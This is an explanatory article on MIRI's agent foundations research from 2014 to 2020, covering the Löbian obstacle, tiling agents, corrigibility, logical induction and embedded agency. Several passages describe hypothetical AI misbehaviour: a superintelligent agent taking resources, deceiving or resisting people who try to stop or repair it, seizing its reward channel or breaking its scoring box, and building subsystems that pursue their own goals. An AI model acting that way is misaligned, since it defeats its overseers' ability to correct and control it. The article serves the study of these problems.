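# MIRI's agent foundations research agenda, 2014–2020

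## The 2014 agenda and why MIRI put mathematics first

The agent foundations agenda is a programme of mathematical research on how to make very capable artificial intelligence safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in December 2014. Nate Soares and Benja (later Benya) Fallenstein, who wrote it, thought that before anyone builds a machine smarter than humans, people need a theory of how an ideal machine would reason and decide.

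In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It is aligned if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or turns itself into by changing its own code. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, means training large neural networks on data so that they learn their behaviour rather than having programmers write it by hand. It was already advancing quickly in 2014, but the agenda barely covers it.

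Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. From 2006 until early 2013, most of its effort went into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012 and announced its present name a month later to avoid confusion with the buyer (MIRI, 2013). In April 2013, MIRI cut back on outreach and turned to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI (*MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, 2013). One reason was that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Another was that mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours.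 At the end of 2013, only one of MIRI's five full-time staff was a researcher. By the following summer, according to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014), AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it, and MIRI planned an overview to give them.

### The paper and its problems

MIRI released its technical agenda overview, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), on 23 December 2014. It covered six research topics, each with a more detailed supporting paper. In July 2016 MIRI announced a new title for the overview. According to an update to the original release note, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI was about to pursue a second agenda, on machine learning, and wanted people to be able to tell the two apart. Springer published the revised text in 2017 in the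 anthology *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.

Soares and Fallenstein's (2014) retitled agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, starts from the claim that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent agent would therefore have reason, by default, to take resources that people are using and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to stop or repair it, even without malice or lust for power. The agenda draws three challenges from this: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are actually beneficial, and, since the first versions will contain mistakes, making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix them.

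Most of the paper concerns reliability. This part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), has four topics.

The agenda begins with world-models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised learner that sees one bit from its environment at each turn and must predict the next. The learner treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment, gives shorter programs more weight (roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a program n bits long), and discards those that contradict what it has seen. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the scheme to AIXI, an agent that also acts and collects rewards. Nobody can run either, because both need unlimited computing power, but they define precisely what good learning would mean. Both treat the agent as outside its environment, observing it only through a narrow channel. A robot's processor, by contrast, is physically part of the world it models and much smaller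 than that world. In 2014 no one had a formal account of which hypotheses an agent inside its environment should consider or how it should weight them.

Another defect of AIXI is that its reward arrives through its observations, so a very capable version would get the most reward by seizing control of the reward channel. An agent with goals about the world itself needs some link between those goals and its world-model. Soares and Fallenstein show how hard this link is to make, using the deliberately simple goal of making diamond. A programmer can define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but it is unclear how to find carbon atoms in a world-model that consists of one long, opaque program. It is also unclear how to apply the definition once the agent learns quantum physics and stops modelling the world in terms of atoms.

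In decision theory, an agent lists its available actions, works out what would happen after each, and takes the best. The second step is hard to define for a deterministic program, because the program will in fact take only one of those actions. The paper's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose, for illustration, that two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent plays this game against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other, so defecting appears to gain a point either way (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). But identical programs make identical moves, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur, and the agent is really choosing between 2 and 1.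 A satisfactory theory has to respect logical links like this one as well as causal links, and nobody knew how to define them. It was also unclear how to treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not someone who has the full blueprint and would need too long to work out where the ball will come out. The theory assumes that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Real reasoners fall short of that whenever they think about a complicated plan or a piece of software.

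One repair is to spread probability over all the consistent ways of labelling logical sentences true or false, and to drop a labelling as soon as a contradiction turns up in it. This requires choosing how much weight each labelling gets at the start. Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive answer in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program can even approximate it.

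Vingean reflection, the remaining HRAD topic, is reliable reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, such as a successor. An agent cannot work out in advance what the successor will do, and an obstacle in mathematical logic also makes it hard for the agent to certify the successor's reasoning.

The agenda gives less space to the other two challenges. Making an agent tolerate its designers' errors depends on corrigibility, a way of reasoning that leaves the agent open to correction. A corrigible agent would, for example, shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. Specifying values becomes the problem of value learning, because nobody can write out human intentions in full. But a system that learns them from examples of happy people might conclude that it should build animatronic figures that mimic happiness.

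### Why tests would not be enough

Although all this could in principle wait until there are systems to experiment on, Soares and Fallenstein argue against waiting, starting with an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified the signal of a nearby computer. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), a longer defence of the agenda's method, considers what would have happened if the researchers had wanted a circuit that works anywhere and had tested candidates on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception, so the tests would not have shown that a circuit could pick up radio signals.

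The example is good, but it supports a narrower point than the agenda needs. Bird and Layzell's trick came to light because their algorithm ran on real hardware, and a test in a simplified model would have missed it. Extending the point to superintelligence takes two more premises. The first is that every test of such a system is a simplified model, because the world will offer it options that its testers never imagined. The second is that the first serious failure may be too damaging to learn from. Soares and Fallenstein believe both. They object to relying on tests plus a gut feeling that the good behaviour will carry over, but they do not dismiss testing, which MIRI later called essential though not sufficient.

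They also want a "formal understanding", which means knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and precisely why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system should work before it exists, but they argue that mathematicians can already study the problem itself.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate this. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that was touring as a show. He correctly concluded that it was a hoax, but partly because he thought no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could, in principle, choose a move. It would trace every legal move from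 the current position, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. It would label each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best option, until the current moves had labels too. No computer can search this whole tree, but a programmer who understands the full search knows what practical shortcuts need to approximate. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in the 1990s, came nearly half a century after Shannon's paper. Soares and Fallenstein thought that the study of general intelligence in 2014 was roughly at the stage Poe had reached with chess.

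MIRI added other cases in 2015. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradox. These cases show that theory can sometimes come first, but they are little evidence of how often it does, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that application has often preceded theory. Their claim is about what ought to happen when lives are at stake. In the first version, they wrote that it was crucial "that the theory come first". In the revised version, they replaced "the theory" with "certain theoretical insights", which is a much weaker requirement.

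### Four filters

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It also had to be uncrowded. They considered program verification absolutely crucial but left it out because an active community was already working on it. The problem had to focus on alignment rather than on making AI more capable in general. Finally, it had to be one that people could not safely delegate to AI systems later.

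The point about delegation best explains the agenda's shape. MIRI expected AI to take over much of computer science, including much of the work on AI itself. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, and most agents would have their own reasons to want better vision. Alignment is harder to delegate, because if an agent has incentives to deceive its programmers, they cannot trust its work on removing those incentives, or on anything else. Even an honest assistant needs a well-posed task. People who have probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning, but without the theory they could only ask for good ways to revise one's confidence in claims, and would have no standard for judging the answer. MIRI aimed to work out in advance only the minimum that people must understand to build a first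 system reliable enough to help with the rest.

The focus filter fits the chosen topics less well. Soares and Fallenstein concede that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to build. They reply that it would make aligned systems in particular "markedly easier" to design. That is plausible if alignment depends on knowing what ideal reasoning looks like, but then the filter depends on a claim that the agenda is meant to establish. In 2015 MIRI restated its criteria as tractable, uncrowded and critical (meaning unsafe to delegate), and no longer listed focus separately.

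Together, the filters gave Soares and Fallenstein reasons not to focus on the machine learning of the day. AI researchers were already moving into the field in large numbers, and their work was improving AI capabilities, which the pair wanted to leave to others. No one knew whether smarter-than-human systems would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred, so they avoided tying the work to any one design.

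MIRI wrote in 2015 that it looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much simpler, for instance with unlimited computing power. Computer vision didn't qualify, because a program like AIXI could learn it by brute force if given an indestructible box that presented pictures with questions about them and scored the answers. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the score. Making diamond did qualify, because nobody could write a program to do it even for a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI saw deep learning as a powerful tool for doing in practice what people already knew how to do in principle, and so as a lower priority for alignment.

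The authors knew that this was a gamble. The first version had a section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", and in the revised text they wrote that by starting early "we inevitably face the risk that it may turn out to be irrelevant". They thought that making no preparations at all was riskier. They were surely right about that, but the real alternative was a different kind of preparation, such as safety work on the learning systems that already existed.

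### The first objections

Readers raised that alternative as soon as Soares announced the paper on an online forum. One doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety ahead of advanced capabilities. This reader thought the two would have to develop together, and that an agenda might need revising if it involved neither building systems nor at least monitoring that work. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be a great help, but replied that no generally intelligent prototype existed and that it seemed imprudent to wait for one. Shannon's idealised solution was real progress over Poe, and without a machine, an idealised solution is much easier to work out than a practical one.

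Another reader pointed out that knowing the basic physics had not been enough to build bridges and aircraft, and that engineers had to experiment alongside the theory. Soares also agreed that experiments were necessary, both before and after the theory, but thought the systems of 2014 were too far from general intelligence for practical work on them to have a high chance of mattering later. Soares thought the missing pieces would require more than improvements such as deeper neural networks.

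The same reader then objected to the chess analogy itself. The reader argued that chess has an exact solution for practical programs to approximate, but the human mind, the only general intelligence anyone has seen, looks like a pile of learned heuristics, with no built-in theory of counterfactuals and no explicit probabilities for logical sentences. The reader asked why anyone should assume that there is an ideal behind it. Soares answered that heuristics must still serve some purpose, and that anyone who can build them with limited computing power should be able to describe a solution with unlimited power. He granted that people could probably reach general intelligence by piling up heuristics and learning methods without understanding them, but he worried that this route might work and that the result would be much more likely to be unaligned.

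## How an agent could trust its successors, 2012–2015

The best-known part of the agenda is its work on Vingean reflection. It starts from the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that if an agent could predict in detail what its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten the world champion themselves, but they had good reasons to expect the moves to be strong. An agent deciding whether to build a smarter successor needs similar reasons to trust it.

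So the agent can't just simulate the successor in every situation and check the results. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced one of the agenda's supporting papers, expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, also violates the principle. An agent that plans by working backwards from the end must work out what it would do in every later situation before it can compare its present options. AIXI has a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. It assumes that its future versions will choose well, so it cannot evaluate whether a change to its own code would be wise. In their model, future versions are an ordinary part of the environment, and the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well.

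### From "it is provable" to "it is true"

MIRI modeled being convinced of a claim as having a mathematical proof of it. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can check each step of a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A proof is a string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "φ has a proof in system T" becomes a statement about numbers. A system that covers basic arithmetic can therefore prove statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable".

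Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent is one that approves successors built like itself, so that the design can repeat without end, like tiles on a floor. In a simple example, an agent faces two registers, or memory slots. It earns $20 if it sets them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, earns nothing if it leaves them alone, and loses $1,000 if it sets them wrongly. The answer is 2 and 6. Suppose that instead of solving the problem itself, this parent agent can build a child that writes a pair of numbers only after proving in T that the pair is correct.

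To a person, building the child looks safe, since it will either earn $20 or do nothing. The parent also reasons in T, and by reading the child's code it can prove this much:

- If the child writes a and b, then T proves that a + b = 8 and a × b = 12.

What it needs is slightly different:

- If the child writes a and b, then a + b = 8 and a × b = 12.

To get from one to the other, the parent has to prove that, for any a and b, if T proves the pair correct, then the pair is correct. Here the parent could avoid this by finding 2 and 6 itself, but it couldn't do that with a smarter child.

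T cannot prove that missing step, even though it looks trivial. For example, T can easily prove that 1 and 1 are not correct, because 1 + 1 is not 8. If T could also prove "if T proves that 1 and 1 are correct, then they are correct", it could conclude that it never proves they are correct. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

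Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is more general. If T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true"), then T already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable in T, then φ".

1. Suppose L has a proof. T can check that proof, so T can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of φ. T can follow all of this reasoning, so T proves □L → □φ.
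2. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is just L written out. So T has proved L.
4. Having proved L, T can prove □L, and step 2 then gives φ.

The argument doesn't depend on φ being true. If a parent reasoning in T adopted the general rule "whatever T proves is true", it could prove that every possible action succeeds, including writing 1 and 1. Without the rule, it can't approve the child, a dilemma called the Löbian obstacle.

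The argument relies on a self-referential sentence and three rules about provability. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief obey the same rules, so the argument isn't limited to proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they include such sentences, and offers two replacements that stay consistent.

### Why the trust runs out

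A parent can trust a child that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and build each further theory by adding trust in the one before:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ", for every φ.

An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but the number is still finite. Even an agent that starts at an infinite level has to give its successor a lower one, and every descending sequence of levels is finite.

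Each step down also reduces the mathematics an agent can prove. In a game that logicians study, a hero cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and the hero always wins. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The theory one level up can prove the general statement, because its axioms imply that Peano arithmetic's proofs of the separate cases are correct. A chain of weaker and weaker successors would lose results like this, even though the successors were supposed to be improvements.

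The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares found that the machine cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory to check proofs. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent checker would accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best possible one.

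### Two ways round

Herreshoff's "waterfall" reverses the direction of the chain. Each theory trusts the next one up (T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on), so there is always another theory to trust. In its plain form, the scheme fails. The theories are identical apart from their numbering, so T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

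Herreshoff's repair was to put a condition on the trust. The new axiom of Tₙ is

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ),

where ψ(n) means "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory". For any given n, a computer can check this, so each theory can confirm its own condition and trust the next. But proving ψ(n) for all n at once would amount to proving set theory consistent, which theories this weak cannot do. T₀ therefore can't show that its proofs survive being moved up the chain, and the collapse doesn't happen.

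The waterfall lets agents trust their successors indefinitely, but only by making them certain of a strange claim, that set theory contains a contradiction. T₀ can still prove that if ψ held for every n, its proofs would carry over and it would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that ψ fails for some n, which means that set theory contains a contradiction. If set theory is in fact consistent, this belief is false.

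Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of theories that prove only true things, but their trust is narrower. Each theory trusts the next only on claims that some checkable property holds at every point, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. Such claims can also cover some choices between infinite futures. Fallenstein and Soares considered an agent that gives later rewards less and less weight, so that everything after a distant date can add only a little to the total. If the rewards and weights are computable, this agent can replace a comparison of two infinite futures with an endless list of comparisons over finite periods, each of which a computer can check.

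Fallenstein's other way round, "parametric polymorphism", keeps one theory for every generation. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, and nothing in the theory settles which. The new axiom is

κ > 0 → (if T proves φ, then φ with κ − 1 in place of κ).

An agent using this theory proves safety for κ steps instead of trying to prove that its successor will be safe forever. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. For larger κ, if the successor acts only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the agent's own step gives the κ steps it had to prove safe.

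The theory is consistent when κ is 0, because the new axiom then has no effect. If the theory holds when κ is n, it also holds when κ is n + 1, because everything it proves is true for n and the axiom relies only on those truths at n + 1. So κ can be as large as one likes. People outside the agent can conclude that it is safe for any number of steps, although the agent never proves that. It is much less clear what κ would mean to the agent, or why a rational agent should hold beliefs about an unspecified number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both schemes as technical ways to overcome the obstacle, not as realistic ways for an agent to think.

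### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too much may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button at some point. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the goal is met either way, it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

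An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button, because it cannot trust its next self's proof and so cannot make this argument. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Any solution to the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

The original waterfall fails this test, but a modified version, the "consistency waterfall", passes it. Parametric polymorphism also passes, because the agent can't prove that waiting will get the button pressed. It can rely on a later self only if κ is greater than 0, and it can't prove that.

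### What was still missing in 2015

By MIRI's summer workshop on the subject, researchers had schemes that solved both of their standard problems, but they still didn't like those schemes. *Vingean Reflection*, an account of the open problems after the workshop, sets harder tests to try to explain why.

In the imitation problem, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it ought to be able to save effort by taking the same action. None of the schemes allowed this. Parametric polymorphism, by then renamed model polymorphism, lets an agent trust a copy about future decisions but not about the present one. One reader thought agents should fail this test, because an agent that passed might, if told it was about to take some action, infer that the action must be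 safe and take it, whatever it was. The author then specified that the copy must have made its decision without imitating anyone.

The notebook problem is about whether an agent can trust its past self. An agent short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes the result in a notebook. A week later, it reads the entry and knows it must have proved the theorem, but for the usual reason it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "φ is provable", or "it is provable that φ is provable", just as it would act on φ. This solves the notebook problem but leaves the original obstacle in place. It also doesn't solve the imitation problem, because an agent watching a copy act can't tell how many layers of "it is provable that" the copy's proof had.

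The self-distrust problem is perhaps the most awkward. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in future, and so may prefer to destroy itself. Waterfall agents avoid this by replacing themselves with a successor, which can be a lightly edited copy, but then they want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Model polymorphism also avoids the problem, but Yudkowsky argued that it does so only on a technicality, because the agent trusts its later self just for being later.

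### From paper to software

The theory also needed to work in practice, at least on a small scale. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented part of it in HOL4, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). They wanted to let a user of HOL4 infer φ from "φ is provable".

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of the prover's logic, an outer one used for reasoning and an inner one that is reasoned about. Earlier work had established that any formula provable in the inner logic is true under every interpretation that fits its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar added a particular interpretation in which the inner symbols have the same meanings as the outer ones. Given a formula, their software proves that the inner and outer meanings match, first for its smallest parts and then for the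 larger parts built from them. If φ is provable in the inner logic, then it is true in that interpretation, and therefore true in the outer logic.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer logic has the extra assumption that a certain kind of infinite set exists, one so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove its existence. The inner logic can't use the same assumption to trust a further copy of itself. To support repeated self-replacement, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets and implemented model polymorphism on top of it.

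They had built a tool for reasoning about self-replacing systems, but no agent used it yet. Their next goal was to build toy models of agents inside HOL, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Fallenstein had wanted to write software because theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The earlier theory had indeed given little warning of the main difficulty, which came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

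### Why not demand a proof for each change?

In an online discussion of the obstacle, a graduate student who had worked on program verification argued that MIRI was making the problem harder than necessary. The student suggested that the AI could accept a change to its code only if the change came with a proof of safety. The AI would miss some changes that were safe but not provably so, but this seemed a small loss. It could also limit itself to changes that were easy to check. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, draw a diagram that included every possible transition between groups and perhaps some impossible ones, and check the diagram. The student said that such methods already worked well on fairly complex software.

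A participant in MIRI's workshops replied that MIRI's work had started with the demand for a proof. The student trusted the first AI because a proof that a change is safe means that the change is safe, and the first AI would need to reason the same way about the second. Nobody approving the first AI in a long series can inspect the millionth, which a far smarter predecessor will have designed on unfamiliar principles. They can only argue that each AI builds safe successors because its own predecessor did. The first AI isn't smart enough to inspect the millionth either, so it needs the same argument, which Löb's theorem blocks.

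The reply is logically sound. But the student also doubted that the problem would come up in practice, since human reasoning doesn't seem to run into it and MIRI had offered no concrete example. The participant agreed about human reasoning and could offer only toy models, because nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI. The participant's case depended on a prediction that such an AI would need more confidence in its changes to itself than ordinary reasoning can give, and would get it from something very similar to formal proof.

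Fallenstein and Soares made a similar bet. They called formal logic an unrealistic way for an agent to reason about the physical world, but considered it a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They also expected similar problems to arise in systems that don't use proofs, and they had one example. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but it ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. However, Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

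Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the difficulty as a sign that the formal theory of a coherent, self-modifying agent was incomplete, but they did not think it would block AI. They regarded their own constructions as only a partial answer.

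## Later results and MIRI's change of course, 2016–2026

In July 2016, MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda, partly as a hedge in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from the learning methods of the time. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between this agenda and agent foundations.

Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out eight topics. Three give up some of a system's independence in exchange for safety: a learner could flag cases that its training data don't settle, imitate a human expert, or act in ways that help an overseer judge its work. The other five concern systems that act without supervision. They cover goals about the world and not just sensor readings, concepts that leave out strange cases, limits on side effects, systems that stop once they have done well enough, and ways to remove the incentive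 to deceive. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that flags ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume they aren't.

The even split can't have lasted long, because MIRI's main effort moved to a different line of work in 2017. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, lists that work directly after agent foundations among the institute's past priorities.

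### Prices for mathematical claims

The 2016 announcement also promised news of a breakthrough on logical uncertainty. The news came that September in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, the reasoner would have to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

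Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for it that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

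A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all allowed labellings, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is immediately worth $1, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents.

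Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If deduction establishes that at least one of two such sentences is true, a trader can buy ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents. Together, the shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

Some sentences refer to their own prices, such as one that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". At any lower price it is true and traders should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell, so no price would settle the market. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

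A long list of good properties follows from the one criterion:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends up at $1 and every contradiction at nothing.
- Prices get ahead of proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. From some day on, a logical inductor gives a probability near 1 to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, perhaps ages before anyone could run the program on n.
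- Where no efficient pattern exists, the prices match the statistics. If distant digits of π are unpredictable, the probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten more followed, which is a good reason to think the criterion captures something real. They had to give up the requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it, because no computable method can satisfy both that and consistency in the limit.

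The logical induction algorithm has severe practical limits. It wastes computing power, has no way to choose which questions deserve thought, and makes no decisions. Its probabilities are guaranteed to become accurate eventually, but the definition sets no limit on how long this takes, and until then they can be nonsense. Shannon's chess procedure was equally unusable, but it gave programmers a much clearer idea of what to approximate than logical induction does.

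### One problem in four parts

Garrabrant then worked with Demski on a new overview of the field, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), which first appeared online in 2018. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through a controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is an agent of this type. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear boundary with it, is smaller than it, can study and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else.

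The 2014 topics become parts of this one problem. Decision theory keeps its name. Embedded world-models covers logical uncertainty and the question of what an agent should do when a goal such as "make diamond" no longer fits its picture of physics. Robust delegation combines Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility, because all three concern an agent that hands power to a more intelligent one. Subsystem alignment is the problem of how an agent can avoid creating parts that work against it, and it has no counterpart among the 2014 topics. An agent that wants to save the world might build a helper that only wants to make money, and any sufficiently broad search for a solution might find something that pursues its own goals.

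Demski and Garrabrant also show that Löb's theorem can lead an agent to choose wrongly in a very simple problem. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0".

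1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the half about the 10 holds because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. So it takes the 5.

More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's mistaken belief about the 10 is self-fulfilling. A similar problem arises with probability, because an agent certain that it won't take the 10 has to divide zero by zero to calculate what the 10 would be worth.

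### The research MIRI kept private

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's largest project was a line of work, separate from embedded agency, that *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described only in outline. MIRI was looking for a new basis for optimisation, as general as gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections) but transparent and easier to align from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could inspect and understand, and to test its ideas about alignment in software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell. The work grew out of ideas that Fallenstein began exploring around 2015.

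Soares kept the new work separate from agent foundations, which continued in parallel, but gave both the same purpose. He called it "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. To illustrate, he recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused, but later mathematicians developed concepts that any student can now learn. Soares wrote that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

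MIRI also decided to keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a good theory of alignable optimisation might help people build more capable AI, much as probability theory had helped to produce machine learning. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely when their work was private. He accepted that outsiders would find it harder to give feedback, contribute, or judge whether the work deserved funding. The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a good deal outside the 2017 project.

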